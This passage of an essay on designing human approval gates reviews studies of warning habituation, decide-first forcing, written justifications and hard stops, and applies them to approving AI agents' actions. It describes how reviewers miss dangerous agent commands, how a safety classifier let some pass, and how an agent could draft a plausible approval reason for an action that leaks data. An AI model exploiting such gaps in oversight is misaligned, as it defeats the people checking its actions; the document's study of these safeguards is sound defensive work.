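Swiping across the key text directs attention to it. The median first swipe took 37 seconds, mostly because people had to work out what to do, but the median fell to under five seconds with practice. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues estimated the lasting delay at three to four seconds per prompt, so fifty prompts would take about three extra minutes. But people can move a pointer over words without reading them. Of the 31 people who swiped and installed from the impostor, 22 could not identify it afterwards.

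Typing the key text is the slowest option, and it does the most to make people read. Some code-hosting services require users to type a repository's name before deleting it. The name is a good choice because it differs between repositories, so users have to look at it each time. If the required word were always DELETE, users would probably learn to type it without thinking within a few days, though the experiments did not test a fixed word. Typing the name confirms only which repository the user is about to delete, not whether a colleague still depends on the code.

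Requiring people to type also leads them to block more good requests. In the permission experiment, only 23% of people granted the harmless request when they had to type, compared with 57% using the plain dialog. That might be acceptable for deleting a database, but not for routine commands.

### Whether people learn their way around it

People might eventually learn to get through any friction without thinking. To test this, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked participants to dismiss as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. At first, only the "yes" button worked, and the key field showed the number of dialogs dismissed. After two and a half minutes, the field changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

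Only 14% of people with the plain dialog obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared, and about six in ten never did. Yellow-on-black text, which had worked well when people saw it once, got 15% to obey the first time. Bright colour that never changes evidently becomes as easy to ignore as plain text. The designs that slowed people down did much better, with 58% for swiping, 59% for the highlight and wait, and 73% for typing. These figures may overstate how well the designs work, because people who found a dialog annoying had more reason to look for a way out.

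That experiment exposed everyone to many repetitions, so it couldn't show a decline. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) varied the number of repetitions. As repetitions increased, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third of its starting level with the plain dialog, but did not fall with the two designs that made people interact with the text.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of the experiment with the original software and got a less encouraging result for swiping.

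| Pressed "no" the first time, after | 1 dialog | 3 dialogs | 20 dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2014 | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Plain, 2019 | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swipe, 2014 | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Swipe, 2019 | 55% | 44% | 37% |

Swiping still beat the plain dialog at every stage, but it no longer seemed immune to repetition. A drop from 55% to 37% in groups of about 90 is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01 on a simple comparison). Busse and colleagues suggest that the pool of Mechanical Turk workers may have changed, for instance because many had become more experienced at taking part in studies. If so, the result is still a concern for real gates, because their users gain experience too.

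The same paper includes a larger experiment with 1,236 people, in which some could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents but lost all of it if they accepted a message from an unknown signer. Swiping worked better in this experiment. With the plain dialog, the share of wrong choices was 16 percentage points higher after twenty dialogs than after one. Swiping offset about 15 of those points, with a plausible range of 3 to 26. Having money at stake also reduced wrong choices by 12 to 14 points. Unlike most reviewers, though, these participants saw the consequences of a mistake immediately.

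The objection is therefore partly right. Falling swipe times show that people do learn the movement, and designers want them to. The harm comes when people also learn to skip the reading, which seems to happen more slowly when the task is hard to complete without reading. Typing has worked best so far, but Busse and colleagues did not retest it, so the evidence that its effect lasts comes only from single sessions run by one team.

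Those sessions lasted minutes, but Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, argue that short studies are a valid guide to longer periods, because the same pattern of decline held over five days. The three-week field experiment also supports this for changing warnings, which kept an advantage even as students grew more careless. Neither study included swiping or typing, and both were much shorter than the months a developer spends with a coding agent.

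### Applying this to agents' prompts

Few studies have yet examined how people approve agents' actions. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues analysed 59 papers on agent security and counted only five on approval during a task, although most of the agent systems they examined rely on it. They also found that researchers pay remarkably little attention to the limits of the people who approve actions. The older experiments remain good evidence about human attention, but their percentages can't be assumed to hold for agent approvals.

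In the installation dialog, the researchers knew that the danger would show up in the publisher's name, so they knew where to direct attention. But an agent's command may run to several lines, and the harmful part could be anywhere in it or in a file it refers to. In the invoice example, making the user type "report.csv" would only ensure that she read a harmless file name. Friction could help her only if the prompt also showed what the file contained.

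## Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Typing a publisher's name makes a reviewer read it, but she can read every word and still accept the machine's recommendation without judging the case herself. Pre-commitment addresses this by having her record her own judgement before she sees the recommendation.

A radiologist, for example, opens an X-ray with the software's findings hidden and records that she sees no fracture. The software then shows that it flagged one, and she keeps or changes her answer. An ordinary log would hold only her final answer, and if that matched the software's, nobody could tell whether she had agreed or given in. With pre-commitment, the hospital has her first answer, the recommendation and her final answer. Once the true diagnoses are known, it can count how often her first answer was right, how often good advice corrected her and how often bad advice misled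 her. Even before then, it can spot a reviewer who drops her own answer whenever the software disagrees.

Pre-commitment is a cognitive forcing function, a step built into a decision that makes the person think before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

### The meal experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing functions on people receiving advice from an AI. The researchers showed 199 Mechanical Turk workers pictures of meals. For each meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained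 few.

Some people worked without AI. Others saw its suggestions immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each swap would cut and how similar the flavours were. The rest used one of three forcing designs. In the first, they decided before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the second, they had to click a button to get the advice. In the third, they were told in a message that the AI was processing the image and had to wait 30 seconds. Each person tried two conditions.

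| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Wrong advice with a plausible explanation lowered people's scores by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. People with forcing still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

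Over all questions, forcing made almost no difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Presumably, people who examine advice more critically also turn down some good advice. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *g* the accuracy gained on those and *l* the accuracy lost on the others, forcing raises overall accuracy only when

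$$e\,g > (1-e)\,l$$

With *g* at 0.19 and *l* at 0.05, *e* has to exceed about 21%. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, so the net gain was tiny. If only one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, accepting it would have to do about 26 times as much harm as mishandling a good one for forcing to be worthwhile. Deleting a live database easily meets that condition, but sending a calendar invitation probably doesn't. These thresholds are rough because *l* is a small difference between rounded averages and could be zero.

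The experiment is also weaker evidence for deciding first than its reputation suggests. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs, found no significant differences among them and did not report the decide-first results separately. Later papers sometimes describe the designs imprecisely. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says the 2021 participants had to consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of the three designs required that. The 2021 result shows that interrupting people before they accept advice can help, but not which interruption works best.

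### Effectiveness against liking

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted this trade-off, and it complicates any plan to put forcing into a product people can stop using. The average difference in liking was small, though. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. But they used each design for only 13 questions, and someone who has to use one all day may be less patient.

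*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes an expert who expects professionals to put up with this sort of friction when the stakes are high, and consumers to abandon it no matter how much it helps them. Professionals often can't abandon it because their employer chooses the software, but they can still enter a careless first answer.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient more often, with a rise from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, the high group improved from 2% to 11%, while the low group's change from 3% to 6% was not statistically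 reliable. Only the high group, which gained more, trusted and liked the forcing designs less. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people less inclined to effortful thought might benefit from stricter designs and still accept them.

Later studies disagree on how much this trait matters. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in need for cognition when they made loan decisions with AI help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment with 373 people that tested three forcing designs on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. None reduced the bias from AI recommendations, and the failure was most marked among people low in need for cognition.

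### Radiologists who go first

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that professionals need this protection too, even though they know far more about their task than Mechanical Turk workers know about carbohydrates. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the other forty were wrong.

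| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these scans wrong. Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers' ratings stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune. Neither study had readers decide first, so neither tests whether doing so reduces the bias.

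Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the remedy in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, while the other eight recorded their own diagnoses before clicking a button to reveal the flags.

Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to report a finding that the AI had flagged (65% against 71%), whether or not the flag was right. On findings where experts seldom disagree about the correct answer, these radiologists were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). By the formula above, deciding first would raise accuracy on these findings only if the AI were wrong more than about a third of the time. It was wrong on 6% of findings overall.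 With so few radiologists, the differences could easily be somewhat larger or smaller, but they are in the same direction as those in the meal experiment.

Order also mattered least for conditions needing immediate care, where the two groups agreed with the AI's flags at nearly the same rate (65% and 67%), possibly because radiologists examine those conditions more carefully whatever the software displays. Fogliato and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation.

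After the AI's flags appeared, the radiologists revised 70 of their 10,560 first diagnoses, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Yet the AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%), which implies that it was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. The radiologists had anchored on their own first diagnoses instead of the AI's. They were also less inclined to consult a colleague about a finding that the AI had not flagged (6% against 11%), and they considered the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group.

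### When the wrong advice comes second

Most of these radiologists kept their first answers, but other people give theirs up. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to rate the defendant's probability of guilt in three criminal cases as high, medium or low, based on witness testimony. A fictitious AI agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third.

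In that third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. The decide-first group then saw the AI's wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% now gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group when they had faced the same choice, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 10 of the 74 people who had decided first fully accepted the AI's assessment, while another 32 chose "medium".

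The first judgement was therefore more accurate than the final one when the AI was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. Only 35% of people judging on their own were correct on both cases where the AI was right, compared with 63% of people who had already seen its assessment. A gate therefore can't just keep the first answer and ignore the second. It could send any case where the reviewer abandoned her first answer to another person, though Agudo and colleagues did not test that.

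Showing the AI's advice only when it contradicts the reviewer's decision saves a step whenever they agree. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. People who decided first and saw only contradictory advice were right 93.2% of the time. This was more accurate than deciding without AI, but not reliably more accurate than seeing its advice immediately.

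With this design, a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI never gets a warning. This happened on 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. On the rest, the AI contradicted a correct answer, and people kept their answer 84% of the time. Counting both shared mistakes and switches to the AI's wrong answer, about 38% of the AI's errors became final answers, compared with 28% when people saw the advice from the start. Each person saw only three wrong predictions per condition, so the exact gap is uncertain.

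Kokje and colleagues also tested advice on request, one of the three designs from the meal experiment. Eighty people asked for it on 27% of the pairs. They asked when they were unsure and then tended to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, so they were no more accurate overall than with advice on every pair.

### Physicians and a language model

A chatbot can adapt to the radiologist's answer, whereas a hidden flag stays the same whatever she writes. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. In one group, physicians consulted the model from the start. In the other, they first worked out their own diagnoses with ordinary references, then pasted them into the model for a second opinion. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, compare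 its conclusions with the physician's and criticise both.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who made their own assessment first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75% the second group scored before seeing the AI's opinion. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to treatment, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

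These physicians revised their answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. After the second opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Part of the difference may be that the model gave them arguments, while the radiologists got only flags and percentages. But the trial provides little evidence about protection against bad advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the model on its own scored at least as well as physicians in either group, so any arrangement that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have produced better scores.

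The trial also revealed a problem that earlier studies could not have had. Everett and colleagues had told the model to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answer, but it evidently didn't, and its second opinion partly repeated the physician's. In a sample of cases where the model had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its list included all three 48% of the time. In matching cases where it hadn't seen any, its list included all three of a physician's first diagnoses only 3% of the time. A designer can prevent this by running the model before the reviewer answers and hiding the result until afterward.

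### What a first answer costs

Deciding first added little measured time in either medical study. The veterinary radiologists averaged roughly 190 seconds per image in either order, although individual speeds varied too much to rule out a real difference. Physicians who decided first took 57 seconds longer on cases that averaged about eleven minutes. The gap rose to 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded the six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

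But in both studies, even the people who saw the AI's answer first had to go through the whole case. Many organisations introduce AI so that nobody has to do that. If an agent drafts a forty-page contract and the reviewer has to draft her own before reading it, the agent has saved her no work. The method is practical when the answer is short, even if the case is long, as with a diagnosis, a risk category, or a decision to pay or refuse a claim.

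Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to change the outcome. That would limit the time and annoyance, but it requires predicting which cases those are. They suggest using the AI's uncertainty to do so, which would miss the cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

Another way to reduce the burden on the reviewer is to hold back only part of the machine's reasoning, so that she has to fill in the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested such partial explanations in two experiments and found that they reduced overreliance. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the second, 210 people corrected short texts. Because the reviewer sees the suggested answer from the start, this method leaves no record of what she would have decided alone.

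A more basic limit is that the reviewer must be able to do the task. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient about half the time when the AI would have been wrong, so they had something to contribute. A reviewer who can't judge a case alone can only guess, and she would be right to drop her guess when a better-informed machine disagrees. Bainbridge's point about operators losing their skills applies here too, since a first answer is only as good as the skill behind it. (Regular periods of work without the aid are one way to maintain that skill.)

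A default value in the form can also make the first answer uninformative. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, every likelihood estimate started at 0%, and radiologists left about three-quarters of them unchanged. Most of those answers were probably correct, because most findings were absent. But nobody can tell a considered 0% from a skipped question, so the field for the first answer should start blank.

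### Fitting it to an agent's actions

An X-ray is separate from the software's answer, so a hospital can show a radiologist the X-ray and hide the answer. But when a coding agent asks permission to run a command, the command is both the machine's recommendation and the thing to judge, so hiding it would leave the reviewer nothing to look at.

One solution is to hide a second machine's assessment instead. The reviewer could judge the command before seeing a safety classifier's result, and the gate could warn her only if she approved a command the classifier had flagged. Anthropic's experiment did not test this arrangement, but the gate would have shown a warning for the 800 dangerous commands that testers approved and the classifier blocked, and none for the 110 that got past both. Kokje and colleagues found the same blind spot with faces.

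The reviewer could also commit to what the result should look like before she sees the agent's output. Unlike a reviewer answering questions about a finished plan, she has nothing yet to agree with. At the invoice gate, a colleague in finance would read the user's original request and write "totals only" before seeing the agent's attachment, which she could do without reconciling the invoices herself. When report.csv then showed her several hundred rows of vendor data, she would compare it with her own words rather than look for a reason to trust the agent.

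## Written reasons and hard stops in prescribing

Besides having a reviewer record what she expects to see, a gate can make her write down why she is going ahead. Hospitals and clinics have the longest experience with this, because their doctors order drugs and tests through software that checks each order against the patient's record and sometimes raises an alert. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it or override the alert, often after giving a reason.

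These gates check a doctor's own order, which she presumably had a reason for before the alert appeared. If she overrides the alert, she is rejecting the computer's advice. A reviewer who approves an agent's command is instead accepting the computer's proposal, and she may have no reason of her own to write down. The medical evidence on written reasons is still the best available, because it comes from real decisions over many months.

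### Typing a reason for an antibiotic

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for influenza, acute bronchitis and colds, which rarely require them. In a trial published in JAMA in 2016, Meeker and colleagues tested three ways of discouraging this. They randomised 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three for 18 months. Every clinician, including those in the control group, also received education on the prescribing guidelines.

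The first method, accountable justification, was a review gate. When a clinician tried to order an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, she saw a prompt to type a justification, which went into the patient's record. The second, suggested alternatives, also showed other treatments at the moment of ordering, but without requesting an explanation. The third, peer comparison, was a monthly email comparing each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers, so it didn't interrupt ordering.

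| Share of visits with an unwarranted antibiotic | Start | Month 18 | Fall beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

The justification prompt had the largest measured effect, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 9.1 points, but the ranges for the three methods overlap too much for the trial to rank them. Peer comparison also worked, while the result for suggested alternatives could be due to chance. Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports that the two effective methods prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients. That figure apparently adds their effects together, since the justification prompt alone prevented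 about one for every fourteen patients.

The control group's rate fell by 11 points without the prompt. The education and the clinicians' knowledge that researchers were watching may have contributed. A clinic that installed the prompt and only compared its rates before and after would have credited the prompt with an 18-point drop instead of 7. Such a comparison could also have misled readers of an earlier pilot. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that unwarranted prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but none of the same three methods had a statistically significant link to the fall.

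Clinicians could have cheated by recording a different diagnosis, since an antibiotic that is unwarranted for bronchitis may be acceptable for sinusitis. If many had done so, prescribing for the other diagnoses should have risen. In the pilot it fell, from 50.3% to 44.7% for sinusitis and sore throats and from 40.2% to 25.3% for other respiratory complaints. Some clinicians could still have changed diagnoses while prescribing declined overall.

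The rates in the table cover only visits where an antibiotic was unwarranted, so they don't show whether the prompt also discouraged clinicians from prescribing antibiotics that patients needed. They are like an unsafe approval rate reported without the legitimate approval rate.

### When the prompts stopped

The researchers then turned off all the interventions and followed the practices for another year. The rates below come from Infection Control Today, and each gap is the difference from the control group's rate. The starting rates differ slightly from the trial's month-18 figures.

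| | Rate at the end of the interventions | Rate in the following year | Gap to control at the end | Gap in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

After the prompt was removed, clinicians who had been typing justifications lost about four-fifths of their advantage over the control group. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) puts the loss at 6.5 percentage points, with a range of 4.2 to 8.8, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Only the peer comparison group still did reliably better than the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The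 researchers suggest that the peer comparison emails made careful prescribing part of clinicians' "professional self-image", whereas the justifications depended on the prompt.

The effect of feedback emails also fades after they stop. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 29 practices where education and peer feedback had cut antibiotic prescribing from 35.2% to 23.0% of visits. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, the rate rose to 28.9%, undoing about half of the reduction.

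In USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, Jeffrey Linder, the follow-up's lead author, concludes that clinics might as well keep the methods permanently because they are cheap. A review gate normally stays in place, so whether it keeps working while in use matters more than the fading of its effect after removal. The trial is encouraging on that point because clinicians were still prescribing far less than the control group after a year and a half, a much longer period than any of the security warning experiments covered.

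But they probably didn't see the prompt often. The 248 clinicians handled nearly 17,000 of these visits in 18 months, or about four a month each, and they wanted to prescribe in only a minority of them. Someone who has to justify an order once or twice a month has time to think about it. The trial isn't evidence that a developer who has to write fifty reasons in an afternoon would take the same care.

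### Why a written reason might work

One possible explanation is that the prompt makes the questionable choice take slightly more effort than the good one. Typing a sentence takes longer than clicking, and a doctor can avoid it by cancelling the order. Some of the installation dialogs similarly delayed only the risky option.

Having to write a reason may also make a doctor reflect on the decision. A doctor who tries to write down why a patient with bronchitis needs an antibiotic may discover that she has no good answer. Typing a repository's name before deleting it can't prompt this reflection, because the user only copies what is on the screen.

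The name "accountable justification" suggests the third explanation. The written reason stays in the patient's record, where a colleague may read it, and "patient wanted it" seems less acceptable there than in the consulting room.

Meeker's justification prompt combined all three, so the trial can't show which one caused the effect. Peer comparison had a similar effect without adding effort to any single order, so doctors' concern about how they look beside their colleagues is evidently enough to change prescribing. That makes accountability a plausible, though unproven, reason the prompt worked. If typing justifications had taught doctors to think differently, more of the effect should have lasted after the prompt was removed.

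Requiring a small amount of effort from clinicians seems to achieve little. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, randomised 1,963 hospital clinicians to one of two alerts about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. One was an ordinary commercial alert that clinicians could ignore, and the other required a response. Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of those that didn't. The trial found no sign that forcing a response helped, though the adjusted range is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a larger harm.

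Making doctors choose a reason from a list may have a slightly larger effect. In 2010, a 793-bed hospital began requiring doctors to do this before repeating a CT scan of the same body part within 90 days. The share of repeat scans they dropped rose from 6.1% to 7.5%. This was a before-and-after comparison, which would have been very misleading in the antibiotic trial, but the hospital's monthly figures showed no earlier trend that would explain the rise.

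A trial could separate the effects of effort and reflection from the effect of accountability by having some doctors type reasons that go into the record and others type reasons that the system visibly discards. None of these trials included a group whose reasons were discarded.

### Blocking the order

A hard stop blocks an order until the prescriber takes a further step, such as phoning the pharmacy. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned orders for warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians went ahead anyway.

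The researchers randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all resident physicians, to the existing practice or to an alert that blocked the order. A clinician ordering warfarin saw an instruction to stop the antibiotic first. A clinician who urgently needed the antibiotic could call the pharmacist or state in the alert window that it was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The researchers called the alert "nearly" a hard stop because of these exceptions.

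In 57% of the 194 hard stops, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The figure was 13.5% of 148 alerts in the control group, where the software logged alerts without showing them. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the hard stop. No other prompt in these prescribing trials changed behaviour as much.

The 57% may be too low. In the hard-stop group, 78 of the 83 reorders were for warfarin, according to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*. A clinician who followed the alert by stopping the antibiotic and then reordering warfarin would seem to count as a failure on this measure. The measure also doesn't track bleeding, which was the reason for the alert.

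The hard stop's effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although clinicians in the two groups still behaved differently at the end. Repetition of this alert probably didn't cause the decline, because only 55 of about 985 clinicians in the hard-stop group ever triggered it. They may have carried over habits from other alerts or learned from colleagues how to get around this one. Some of the decline could also be noise, because there were so few alerts each month.

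Four patients in the hard-stop group did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after about six of its planned seven months. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

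The four patients were about one in thirteen of the 52 whose orders triggered the hard stop. Whether the alert was justified despite this depends on how many bleeds it prevented, which nobody knows. Strom and Schinnar say that finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

The exits did not protect these patients, even though one exit was meant for preventive use of the antibiotic. Clinicians used that exit only seven times. The low number also suggests that they didn't abuse it, perhaps because doing so would have meant stating something false about a particular patient, which is harder to do than clicking "override".

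Hard stops are easier to defend when a delay does little harm. A patient can usually wait for a repeat blood test, but not for an anticoagulant. Procop (2014) describes a system that blocked 11,790 unnecessary duplicate laboratory tests over two years, saved $183,586 and had no reported ill effects. In a comparison at the Cleveland Clinic, a hard stop that doctors could lift only by phoning the laboratory and justifying the test was effective 92% of the time, against 43% for an alert they could click past.

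A systematic review of hard stops found that they worked better than softer alerts in three of the four studies that compared the two. Eleven studies reported unintended consequences, including delayed care and staff avoiding the blocked route. An agent's gate that blocks an action whenever nobody answers in time, as Amazon's guidance recommends, would have the same problems. Blocking by default is a poor choice for urgent actions such as restarting a failed hospital server, though it is safe for deleting a database.

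### What people write when the alerts never stop

Drug alerts are usually frequent and not carefully chosen. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh over 31 months, or about 4,700 a day. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts per drug. Doctors overrode 95.2% of all alerts, and each time they had to pick a reason from a menu and could add a comment.

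Doctors picked the menu option "no overridden reason selected" in 37.7% of overrides. In another 43.4%, they picked "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. About four in five overrides therefore had no clinical reason recorded. Doctors typed something in 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the legible entries, such as "allowed by doctor", were hardly more informative.

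A decision can be sound even when the written reason is empty. Pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5% of them appropriate, which suggests that many alerts were not worth a thoughtful answer. But they judged only 16 of the 37 overrides of new drug allergy alerts appropriate, and a mistake there can cause anaphylactic shock. Doctors evidently dismissed dangerous alerts in the same routine way as the others.

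Requiring a reason doesn't fix this. At medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, prescribers had to give a reason for overriding an alert about a critical drug interaction, and 53% of the responses were "no reason provided". Only 20% of the reasons for these alerts were clinically useful to the pharmacists who verified the orders.

Elsewhere, doctors mostly choose reasons that sound better. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, the most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (44%) and "will adjust dose as recommended" (17%). The same two led the list in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where physicians overrode 92% of the alerts. Both are promises about future care, so they can't be false when the doctor selects them. A menu of such reasons makes a careless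 override look the same as a careful one. In the primary care study, the researchers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate because they exposed patients to risks such as seizures or dangerously low blood pressure.

Free text is useful when people take the trouble to write it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease that appeared 1,243 times and drew 98 comments. Some doctors explained that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, others that they disagreed with the advice or that the alert disrupted their work. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, also found many reasons stating that the alert was inaccurate. The people who maintain the alerts can use such comments to learn which alerts to remove.

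Wright and colleagues also noticed that some reasons deferred to another person, even though other users often can't see override reasons. A doctor who writes "per cardiology" in a field that cardiology never opens is not accountable to anyone for it. Meeker's clinicians wrote their reasons in the patient's record. They probably didn't have to do so very often, and the reasons concerned one narrow kind of order that usually shouldn't be placed. Any of these differences might explain why their prompt worked while ordinary override boxes fill up with "CCCC". A designer who copies only the text box is most likely to get meaningless entries too.

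### When a language model writes the reason

Clinicians in the antibiotic trial had to write their own justifications. Today, a doctor could have a language model draft one from the patient's chart, or the ordering software could fill it in. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested how this affects prescribing decisions, so what follows is an argument from the older results.

When a model drafts the written reason for an order, the doctor can approve it with one click, which removes nearly all the effort. It probably also removes most of the reflection, because she no longer has to look for a reason and discover that she doesn't have one. Even the model in Everett and colleagues' trial, which was meant to criticise physicians' diagnoses, tended to repeat them. A model used only to justify an order is probably even less likely to question it.

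The doctor might still be accountable, because her name is on the note. But she would be answering for a respectable paragraph instead of her own "patient wanted it", so she would no longer feel the embarrassment that may have made the prompt work.

Machine drafting would also hide the evidence that a gate is failing. Alsaidan and colleagues could tell from the gibberish doctors typed that the doctors had stopped engaging. If a model had written the entries, every override would have had a fluent, specific reason, and the hospital's records would have seemed to improve while the decisions stayed the same.

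Letting the model draft the reason may make sense if the purpose is to inform the next reader. A pharmacist verifying an order would learn more from an accurate summary of the chart than from "no reason provided". The model could write that summary, and the system could separately ask the doctor for something the chart doesn't contain, such as what she heard in the patient's chest or what the patient said about an earlier reaction. Software could also compare her answer with the record and point out contradictions. No trial has tested either idea.

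An agent that needs approval for an action may also draft the reason for approving it. At the invoice gate, the agent could fill in "Sends the auditor the summary the user requested". That matches the user's request and what the reviewer expects to read, so she could sign it without opening report.csv.

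## Questions to answer before accepting an AI's plan

Reviewers can answer a generic request for a reason with the same stock phrase every time. They can instead be asked a question about the specific proposal. An agent's plan is a good place to try this because one approval covers many later actions, and users already seem to examine plans more closely than single commands.

### The plan-review experiment

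In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people from the research platform Prolific and interviewed 12 others. For each of five writing tasks, the 214 people read an AI's plan and the draft made from it, and rated how ready these were to use.

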